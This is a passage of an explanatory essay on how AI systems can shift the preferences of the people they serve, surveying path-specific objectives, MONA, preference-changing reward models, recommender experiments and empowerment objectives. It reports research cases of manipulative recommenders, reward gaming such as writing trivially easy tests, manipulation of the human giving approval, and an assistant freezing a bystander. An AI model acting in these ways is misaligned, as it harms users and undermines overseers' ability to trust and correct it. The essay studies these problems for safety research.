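A small change to the panda example shows how the objective can fail to prevent steering. Suppose the user clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.6. With tastes held fixed, five panda posts now get 1.38 expected clicks, more than the cat posts get. The recommender therefore shows pandas, and the user becomes just as fond of them as if it had planned the change.

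Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this tendency an impact incentive: every optimal policy shifts some variable away from its baseline, whether or not the shift helps the AI. An impact incentive can exist whenever the causal diagram has a path from the decision to the variable and a path from the decision to the score, even if the two paths are separate. Freezing the preference model leaves both paths in place.

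Designers could instead penalize the AI for any change in the user's opinions. But then opinions would affect the score again, so the AI would have an incentive to keep them where they are. Carey thinks this suits designers who want a recommender to actively defend users against political extremism, for example by suppressing content meant to radicalize them. A path-specific objective suits designers who want users to be free to discover new interests, as long as the AI isn't manipulating them into it.

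Armstrong and Gorman found a more serious problem, in which the AI keeps manipulating people as if the objective had never changed. Their example is a mobile game that pairs each new player with a stronger opponent. The game can choose an opponent with a plain longsword or one with an expensive, flashy mace. The weapons are equally good, and new players know this, but those who lose to the mace come to believe it is better and buy it. They also learn to fight with a mace by watching their opponent.

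Suppose the designers protect players' ranking of the weapons and tell the AI to predict purchases as if the ranking had not changed. The AI then has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned to use a mace without coming to prefer it. It has never seen such a player, because the ranking and the skill always change together. Its data fit two explanations equally well:

- Players buy the mace because they rate it more highly. With the ranking held fixed, they would buy the longsword, so the AI has no reason to choose the opponent with the mace.
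- Players buy the mace because they know how to use it. Holding the ranking fixed then changes nothing, and the AI keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

More data may include a few players who learned to use the mace without coming to prefer it, but they are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its plans for every player on the artist. Armstrong's earlier work with Mindermann found a similar problem, in which behaviour also fitted more than one explanation.

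Whether an incentive exists can even depend on how someone draws the agent. Carey gives the example of a Q-learning program that can be drawn in two ways, although the program and its effects on the world are the same in both. One diagram shows an agent choosing actions to maximize reward. The future state then lies on the path from the agent's action to its objective, so the agent has an incentive to influence it. The other diagram shows an agent choosing whichever action the program currently estimates to be worth the most, which takes the future state off that path and removes the incentive.

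### A score that experiments can't measure

Path-specific objectives combine two histories that can't both happen. One part of the world develops as if the AI had acted, while the delicate part develops as if the AI had taken the default action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't determine what the score should be, except for effects one step ahead.

For example, suppose that half of all users would become keen on football under the default feed, and that half would stay on the site under a new feed. The new feed earns 1 point for each user who is in both halves, so it scores 0.5 per user if the halves are the same people and 0 if they don't overlap. Researchers can measure the size of each half by giving different feeds to different people, but they can't find out whether the halves overlap, because they can't give the same person both feeds at once.

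This is easy in a simulation, because the programmer can rerun the same simulated user with a different feed, but studying real people requires assumptions. Carey cites work in which Carroll and colleagues infer a user's hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long periods, then estimate what the user would have clicked on. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how accurately they model changes in preferences.

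Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. In their own experiment, they left loyalty unprotected because they saw it as a reward for good service. But loyalty in the simulation is how often a user comes back, and a parent worried about a teenager's phone use might well want to protect that first.

### When the protected part is the point

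An AI that ignores its effects on a delicate state also ignores the harm it does there. Carey and colleagues' 2020 paper uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose a recording directly adds 5 marks to the average test score but also leads students to skip class, which lowers the score by 8. The lecturer should keep the lecture offline. If attendance is treated as delicate and the default is no recording, a lecturer with a path-specific objective counts the 5 marks but not the 8, and puts the lecture online.

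Now consider a tutor whose only honest route to a better exam score is the pupil's understanding:

lesson → understanding → exam score

Suppose a pupil would get 50 without help and 70 after a good lesson. A tutor scored as if the pupil's understanding had developed without the lesson expects 50 whether it teaches well, teaches badly or does nothing. This scoring gives it no reason to teach well, even though understanding seems a natural candidate for protection because it is hard to specify and easy to damage. Making an ordinary lesson the default wouldn't help, because every lesson would then get the same credit as the ordinary one.

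The problem is worse if the tutor also marks the exam and could add 10 points by marking generously. Generous marking doesn't work through the pupil's understanding, so it counts in full and scores 60, which means the tutor still has a reason to cheat even though the objective has removed the reason to teach.

Much of what people want from an assistant works this way. The drone coach was meant to make its learners more skilled, and the robot arm that exaggerated its drift was useful because people learned from it. Protecting other people's movements in the same way would produce the robot that freezes in a crowd.

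The obvious fix is to protect only part of the pupil's mind, such as self-esteem, political views and attachment to the tutor, and leave knowledge of algebra open to influence. This is probably the most sensible way to use the method, but the designers would need a diagram with a separate node for each of these and a way to observe each one. They would also face Armstrong and Gorman's problem. A pupil who learns algebra from an inspiring tutor usually becomes more attached to the tutor too, so the AI may never observe the two changing separately.

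### Whether such an agent is coherent

A path-specific agent can predict that people will react and still choose as if they won't, because its predictions and its objective are separate parts of the program and only the objective leaves the reaction out. Carey describes the agent as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable. People sometimes do the same on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues mention judges, whose role may require them to apply the law as it stands and ignore political consequences they can foresee.

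A drawback is that the score the agent uses to choose can differ greatly from the score it will get. A comment on Taylor's post gives an extreme case. An AI outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and responds with 0 or 1, and the AI gets a point if the two differ. The opponent always copies the AI, so the AI always gets 0. Under Taylor's rule, the AI ignores its effect on the opponent and treats the opponent's response as if it came from a separate run of the AI's own policy. The best policy under this rule is to choose at random, which has an imagined score of 0.5. Losing every round isn't evidence against the 0.5, because the 0.5 doesn't predict the score the AI will actually get.

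Taylor's rule also discards useful evidence. In another comment's example, a coin decides whether a human will press a button, and the AI sees the coin first. Paperclips are worth 3 if the human presses the button, and staples are worth 2 if not. An AI that used the coin would make whichever item was about to be valuable and average 2.5. Under Taylor's rule, the AI treats the imagined button as independent of the coin, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. Farquhar and colleagues' policy and state baselines avoid this mistake because they start from the current state of the world, which would include the coin.

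Planning over several steps causes a further problem. Before pushing anyone, the ice-cream agent values a push followed by the short path at 0. After an accidental push, it values the short path at 10. Both values follow from the same rule, but the agent's earlier plans leave out an opportunity that it would later take. Taylor considered a ten-step game in which a human presses a shutdown button once the AI has made eight paperclips. Taylor looked for a rule that would stop the AI from making more paperclips after that, but found none that was reflectively stable, meaning roughly that an agent following the rule would have no reason to abandon it.

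So the agent is coherent in the sense that its choices follow from a definite rule, but the rule may stop working as the agent learns more or gains the ability to change itself.

### Replacing outcomes with a supervisor's forecast

Farquhar later led work at Google DeepMind on a related method that doesn't require designers to pick out a delicate state. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an AI to maximize only the reward for its current step:

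reward = immediate reward + approval

An overseer gives the approval by judging how useful the action is likely to be later. The AI can therefore carry out long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. MONA cuts every path through the future, whereas a path-specific objective cuts the chosen paths through the delicate state. Under MONA, the AI provably has no control incentive over later states or rewards.

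In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. The model trained with MONA received less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA gave no incentive to make the tests easy, because the reward for the tests didn't depend on how well the later program did.

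This method would let the tutor teach. A schoolteacher could approve a lesson because it looks likely to help, without rewarding the tutor for how the pupil actually changes. But the approval has to come before the results. In another experiment, the AI went back to gaming its reward over several steps when approval depended on outcomes. If a schoolteacher learned from exam results which lessons worked and approved lessons accordingly, the problem could return.

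The researchers also state that the AI keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, so the tutor would have a new person to steer. MONA can't prevent sycophancy in a single reply, they say. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because they think the risks it guards against are still limited and because an AI trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to understand.

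## Which preferences count when the AI can change them

An assistant that someone uses for years will change them, whether or not its objective gives it a reason to. Someone then has to decide which version of the person it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request or her new one. It could also have spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health until she was happy eating burgers, which would count as a success by her final preferences.

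### A reward function that moves

The paper describes such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A DR-MDP has a family of them, R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each condition θ the person might be in, and its transition rule covers the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to state s′ and condition θ′, starting from state s and condition θ. Here θ includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as beliefs and moods. Each R_θ also scores what the AI does when the person is in a different condition, much as a sober person can have a view on what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk.

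A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected total of R_θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach.

The main example concerns Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If it stops, he goes back to his original views. These are the scores per step:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
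|---|---|---|
| By original Bob's preferences | 10 | −100 |
| By converted Bob's preferences | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the AI never to show him such content, even if he has already been converted, while converted Bob wants the AI always to show it. No policy satisfies both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

If the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, doing nothing for three steps earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing the content every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over two steps, the totals are 20 and 0. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead therefore changes Bob's preferences, although he objects when it starts.

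Carroll and colleagues consider the seemingly simpler approach of treating θ as part of the state of the world and using one reward function that depends on it. They argue that the obvious way to do this is to score each step by the person's current preferences, which adopts, without argument, the objective that leads the AI to convert Bob.

### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives on several examples. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it, with a reward of −10 per step.

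| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | What the AI does to original Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person's preferences at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial | The person's preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
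| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Current preferences, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
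| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time come close to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. This objective assumes that a point for one version of a person is worth as much as a point for another. In one of the paper's examples, the original person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, and the influenced person gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15 points, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences the person even though both versions prefer inaction, because the influenced version gives both actions higher scores.

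Bob can't protect himself by reporting a bigger loss either. If original Bob raised his objection in proportion to the number of steps, converted Bob could raise his enthusiasm to match, and both numbers would keep rising without end.

The final-preference objective is worse because it counts only the preferences a person ends up with, not any objections they had earlier. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF resembles this objective, because people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. In Derek's case, the AI keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. He goes back to wanting to be a poet, so his years of poetry score well under his final preference.

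An AI scored only on a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change that person, even though later preferences don't affect its score. For example, Derek's initial preferences put a high value on being a poet, so the AI pushes him to become one. Living as a poet makes him averse to it, so the AI has served his initial preferences by moving him away from them. It then keeps him writing, however unhappy he is, because his unhappiness doesn't count toward the score.

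More often, the initial objective would lock people into the preferences they started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI keeps him that way, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because while he is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

The paper's hypothetical version of the cooking video game Overcooked shows both kinds of pressure. A player can deliver onions or plates and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each dish takes three onions and one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. With real-time scoring, a robot partner could gain by blocking the plates until a player who prefers plates gives up and learns to like onions. With initial scoring, it could gain by keeping the same player away from onions, even when carrying one would help the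 team, because they might start to like delivering onions.

The natural-shift objective lets preferences develop, but only as they would have without the AI. It corresponds roughly to path-specific objectives with a policy baseline. If nobody intervenes, Derek keeps wanting to be a poet, so the AI pushes him into poetry under this objective too. The objective also rules out helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

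Privileged preferences work well if the designers choose them well, but the formalism includes no method for choosing them. Choosing the ambitious Derek's preferences gives the same result as before. The constrained objective forbids influence, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

### Penalizing shifts in a simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already tried out the natural-shift idea in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They proposed that, before releasing a recommender, companies predict how it would change its users. They trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network learned to predict each user's next preferences, so the researchers could use it to simulate how those preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody had used yet.

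They judged the preference changes against "safe shifts", changes the designers are willing to trust. The reference points were the user's initial preferences and the preferences that would develop under random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues also used both as baselines.

The users were simulated, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Their tastes could change, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The first two recommenders below maximized engagement alone. The third maximized the sum of engagement and the scores its recommendations would get under the two sets of reference preferences.

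| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead pushed users' tastes towards a single spot. Judged by the preferences users would otherwise have had, its choices had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. The third left tastes much closer to both reference points, but its engagement was about 30% lower than the first's. Its higher total is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximize this.

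These results came from training on the simulated users. A company would have to train on a learned model of its users, so the researchers tried that too. The recommender with the added terms still did well, with a true total of 15.52. The recommender trained without them had an engagement score of 6.40 and a true total of only 3.36. The estimate of that total from the learned model was 7.17, more than twice the true value, though the estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly. A company relying on such a model might therefore underestimate how harmful a manipulative recommender is.

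The researchers built the environment to reward manipulation, and their method has to assume how preferences lead to choices. The experiment shows that designers can measure and reduce a shift in preferences after they choose the reference points to compare it with.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

Limiting how many steps ahead the AI plans may not let a designer avoid the choice. Researchers had given conflicting advice about this limit, and the 2024 paper explains why. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow influence time to take effect. It also makes the AI account for the long-term harms of influence, which it would miss with a shorter horizon.

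The paper's Theorem 1 covers the second effect. It applies to a finite, deterministic problem with two possible reward functions, where a change from the first to the second is permanent. Suppose the best long-run score per step after the change, judged by the person's new preferences, is higher than any policy can achieve without the change. Then, for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy under real-time scoring changes the person, even if the gain per step is small. For example, if changing a user loses 200 points but raises the score from 5 to 6 points per step, the loss is recovered after 200 steps.

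With clickbait, by contrast, planning further ahead helps. A reader who clicks on a misleading headline trusts the site less afterwards. A recommender that plans one step ahead counts only the click, so it shows the headline. One that plans further ahead shows proper news until the last step, when it switches to clickbait. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to make addicting users profitable.

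Influence can also be optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's examples, leaving a person alone gives 1 point per step, while influencing them gives −10, −10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

It is also not always clear how far ahead a system plans. Some recommenders choose only the next video, but base that choice on how long they predict the user will keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the system's own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that long-term planning would have found.

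### What every version of a person would accept

ParetoUD is the paper's own attempt at an objective that allows only good influence. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

E[Σ R_θ | π] ≥ E[Σ R_θ | do nothing], for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another. The rule never involves comparing one version's points with another's, so it avoids the problem with real-time scoring. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had suggested a similar test for nudges, in which people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

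The paper illustrates ParetoUD with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career, but the rule doesn't determine which.

Such agreement is rare in the other examples. Over three steps, converting Bob scores −300 by his original preferences, while doing nothing scores 30, so conversion fails the test. Any other policy that shows him conspiracy content fails too, which leaves only inaction. Inaction always passes because the test compares each policy with inaction, and any other policy fails if even one version of the person's preferences ranks it lower. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, the designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

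Bob's numbers also fit a case that many people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and inaction 10. Once energized, she rates a nudge 100 and inaction −100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Under ParetoUD, the AI doesn't nudge her. The real-time objective gets her to exercise, but it also converts Bob. The two problems are mathematically identical, so any rule based only on the numbers must treat them the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants. In these cases, even knowing what the person wants in every condition, and exactly how the AI's actions would change that person, doesn't determine what the AI should do.

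Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Designers have to either accept an AI that often does nothing or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count, and societies hold elections even though social choice theorists have proved that no voting system satisfies every reasonable requirement.

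This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the problem makes helpful AI impossible, but it gives designers little guidance. Someone who would encourage Diana and leave Bob alone is probably relying on facts that aren't in the model, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true.

### Two proposals from 2026

Recent proposals put some of those facts back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user's values V are a list of numbers, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the set of values that works best in current conditions. At every step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The user's values change by

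α(M − V) + w(E − V)

plus the influence of neighbours and some random exploration. The first term is the assistant's pull towards its record of the user, and the second is what the user learns from experience.

The assistant's record is always slightly out of date, so the assistant holds the user back. If E moves at a constant speed v, and we ignore neighbours and exploration, the equations imply that the user eventually trails E by a constant distance of (v/w)(1 + α/λ). With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, that is three times the distance for a user without an assistant. People in the model also use an assistant more when its record matches their values, so a user whose values are out of date can keep relying on an assistant whose record is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed strength of alignment risks locking values in, and they favour a strength that adapts.

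This explains how lock-in could happen without anyone intending it, but it doesn't settle which changes are good. The model measures success by closeness to E, which acts as a privileged set of preferences. E can differ between groups, so in a community of conspiracy theorists, Bob could score well by coming to share their beliefs. The paper says it makes no ethical prescriptions, and that resisting social pressure is sometimes a moral necessity.

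Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address the choice more directly. They accept DR-MDPs but think ParetoUD would too often recommend inaction. In their view AI will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should set limits on how it does so. They propose that an AI improve its best estimate of a person's well-being subject to five constraints. Four of them are:

- **Inner coherence:** the AI may not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
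- **Reflective endorsement:** the person must not regret the outcome too much, judged by their preferences at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences may not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI may not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences.

The last of these distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. Somebody has to judge what is false, but that is often easier than judging which preferences are better. Checking for false beliefs wouldn't settle Derek's case, since he might know all the facts about poets' lives and still want to be a poet.

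The second and third constraints bring back problems from the eight objectives. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because once converted he endorses his conversion. It would protect Derek if he ended up an unhappy poet, but an AI could satisfy the requirement by letting him stop just before the evaluation. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a longer period.

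Bounded influence with a limit of zero is close to the constrained objective, and setting a higher limit requires a judgement about how much influence is acceptable. The formula also compares average preferences. If opinions are positions on a scale, an AI equally likely to push a moderate person to either extreme would leave the average unchanged and so stay within the limit.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal also requires choosing a baseline. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing path leads through addiction or violence, and that no one can say which changes are improvements without further normative commitments. So their proposal doesn't resolve the dilemma, but it breaks one large judgement into smaller ones that people can inspect and argue about separately.

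Their fifth constraint applies when the AI can't tell what a person wants, or when the person's preferences conflict or are unstable. The AI should then protect the person's capacity to shape their own future, which Kanwal and Tran call empowerment. They give no formula for this constraint.

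## The proposal to maximize a person's ability to choose

Several researchers have proposed ways to measure the power that Kanwal and Tran wanted AI to protect, and some have built assistants that try to increase it. Having more options helps with almost any goal, so such an assistant wouldn't need to infer what anyone wants or decide which version of a person to serve.

To guard against manipulation as well, a measure of a person's ability to choose should penalize an AI for persuading them to want less, but not for telling them a relevant truth.

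### Counting reachable outcomes

The standard measure, empowerment, borrows the idea of channel capacity, which engineers use for the amount of information a wire can carry. The person's actions are the signal, and the state of the world afterwards is what arrives. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, which is in essence

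empowerment = max I(A; S′), taken over all ways of choosing A

A is the person's next few actions and S′ is the state they lead to. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits that the state reveals about the actions.

Someone who can walk into any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the doors are locked, they have 1 bit. Empowerment also depends on how reliably the person's choice determines which room they end up in. If all four doors are unlocked but a crowd sweeps the person into a random room half the time, they can still reach every room, but their empowerment falls to 0.45 bits.

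Suppose an AI persuades the person to always pick room one. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, because the maximum covers everything they could do, whether or not they would do it. Changing what people want therefore doesn't lower their empowerment.

The measure also gives an AI no credit for telling a person the truth. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By this measure, we practically have that money already, even though we don't know the keystrokes. An AI that reminded someone of a forgotten password would score nothing for it, because they could always have typed the right characters.

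A reader of Cannell's essay imagined a machine that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. That person would have enormous empowerment but would not know how to use it.

### Counting what people actually do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, added up over time. Someone who visits the four rooms equally often has 2 bits at each choice. Someone who picks room one 70% of the time and each of the others 10% has 1.36 bits. A person persuaded always to pick room one has 0, so persuasion does lower this measure.

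But it would also fall to 0 if the person learned that the book they needed was in room one. This truth would lower it as much as propaganda that led to the same choice. The assistant could even raise it by making people fickle. If the assistant convinced the person with 1.36 bits that all the rooms were equally good, they would have 2. Looking further ahead would give the assistant a reason to share some truths, such as a warning about a fire, because an injured person will have less influence later. It wouldn't give the assistant a reason to share a truth that only makes a decision easier.

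Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment, E, and the reward people get:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational person with rationality β, taken over many goals they might have. The theorem shows that raising E raises the minimum possible value of J. The proof requires a long enough horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and goals spread evenly over all the states. The last condition poorly describes a person with one firm wish. The theorem also doesn't cover an assistant that changes what the person wishes for.

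To estimate effective empowerment, the assistant learns to predict future states twice, once with the human's current action as an input and once without it. It earns the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

log [P(future | state, human's action) / P(future | state)]

The assistant gets no reward if the person's action doesn't affect what happens. It never infers the person's goal, but it still has a human model because its predictions depend on how the person behaves.

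The main tests used the cooking game Overcooked, with a program trained to imitate human players as the partner.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method outperformed the other methods in all three kitchens, but those methods rarely did better than an assistant that acted at random, so the comparison was a weak test. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full. It followed the partner's lead because doing so made the partner's choice matter more.

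Myers and colleagues' experiments included no real people. They warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but a couple who want a child would not want an assistant to discourage them from having one. They also note that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a system for making someone, such as a political opponent, powerless.

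### Finishing only the obvious code

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming assistants, which often guess wrongly what the programmer is building and leave them to clean up. Their method finds the places where a programmer has a real decision to make:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each successive piece of what came next.
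3. Multiply the probabilities together until the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and then stop.

Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8. The first three multiply to 0.81, but the fourth lowers the product to 0.41, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. This is anticipation, and the assistant uses its prediction of the person to decide when to stop writing.

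In a test on 554 competition problems, with a language model playing the programmer, an assistant with 8 billion parameters had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each spent 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Rival |
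|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were all statistically significant. People clearly liked an assistant that interrupted less, but the differences might have been smaller against an assistant whose suggestions were equally short and infrequent. The threshold for stopping was also much looser than in the simulations. By the paper's formula, the assistant for the simulated programmer stopped when the probability of its text fell below about 80%, while the one that people used could continue down to about 6%, so it left them fewer decisions than the theory suggests.

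The study is evidence that this kind of assistance is pleasant to use, but it isn't evidence about manipulation, because neither assistant had much opportunity to change what a programmer wanted.

### Bystanders

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this on small grids where a user and a bystander each walk towards changing goals and an assistant moves boxes for the user. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander had less than this baseline when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and when it inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

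| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so a rate near 50% is not very alarming by itself, but 96% is. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant's calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so that assistant has less to gain from freezing the bystander.

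The assistant still harmed the bystander in less obvious ways. In one layout, it moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never let them out because doing so wouldn't help the user.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user then earned significantly less, and the theory doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

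### Cannell's case for empowerment

Cannell thinks empowerment is nearly all that a safe AI needs. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth and health, so an AI that aimed to empower people over a long enough period would make nearly the same plans as one that knew their goals. It would also avoid locking in a mistaken account of human values, which change over time anyway.

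In a brief answer to the problem of manipulation, Cannell accepts that the AI would probably use "clever words" to influence people towards greater power, and might eventually alter their minds. But Cannell argues that such changes are "likely in our long term best interest" because power serves nearly every goal. Cannell also argues that doing the work itself would usually be easier for a very capable AI than changing people.

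The first part of this answer assumes that the person's goals survive the change. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that an AI that only maximizes people's power gains nothing from what they do with it, and does better if they don't use it up. It would therefore have an incentive to turn everyone into someone who wants power for its own sake. Another reader compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for a person with one that spends Monday brainwashing the person into gathering resources themselves. Both leave the person with more resources from Tuesday on, and the reader couldn't see how the formula would distinguish them.

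Cannell replied that the first plan would work better. That may often be true, but then the AI would avoid brainwashing because it is inefficient, which is a weaker protection than counting it as a harm. An AI of this kind could talk someone out of their friends and hobbies if giving them up would make the person wealthier. It would readily tell them about a good investment but might not mention a concert they would love to spend the money on.

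Readers also pointed to an earlier experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When its objective gave too much weight to empowerment, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because a craft on the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell answered that landing would be the empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and a mission to continue afterwards. But Cannell accepts that an AI maximizing empowerment alone would always put long-term options ahead of a nice meal, and proposes that it learn people's actual values for such short-term matters. This explains the "almost" in the title, but it means the AI must still infer some of people's values, which maximizing empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

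### Doing no worse at any goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a criterion in 2020 that keeps track of goals without requiring the AI to know which one a person has. An AI is non-obstructive if

V(g | AI on) ≥ V(g | AI off), for every goal g in a chosen set

V(g) measures how well the person would do at goal g, given how they would really act. ParetoUD has the same form, but it covers the preferences a person could come to have, while Turner's set covers goals they might have had from the start.

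In the four-rooms example, the set contains one goal for each room. With the AI off, the person reaches whichever room they want, so V is 1 for all four goals. An AI that persuades everyone to pick room one leaves V at 1 for that goal and reduces it to 0 for the others, so it fails the test. Turner gives the similar example of someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever they liked beforehand. If the signs on rooms two and three are swapped and the AI tells people so, those who want these rooms do better, nobody does worse, and the AI passes.

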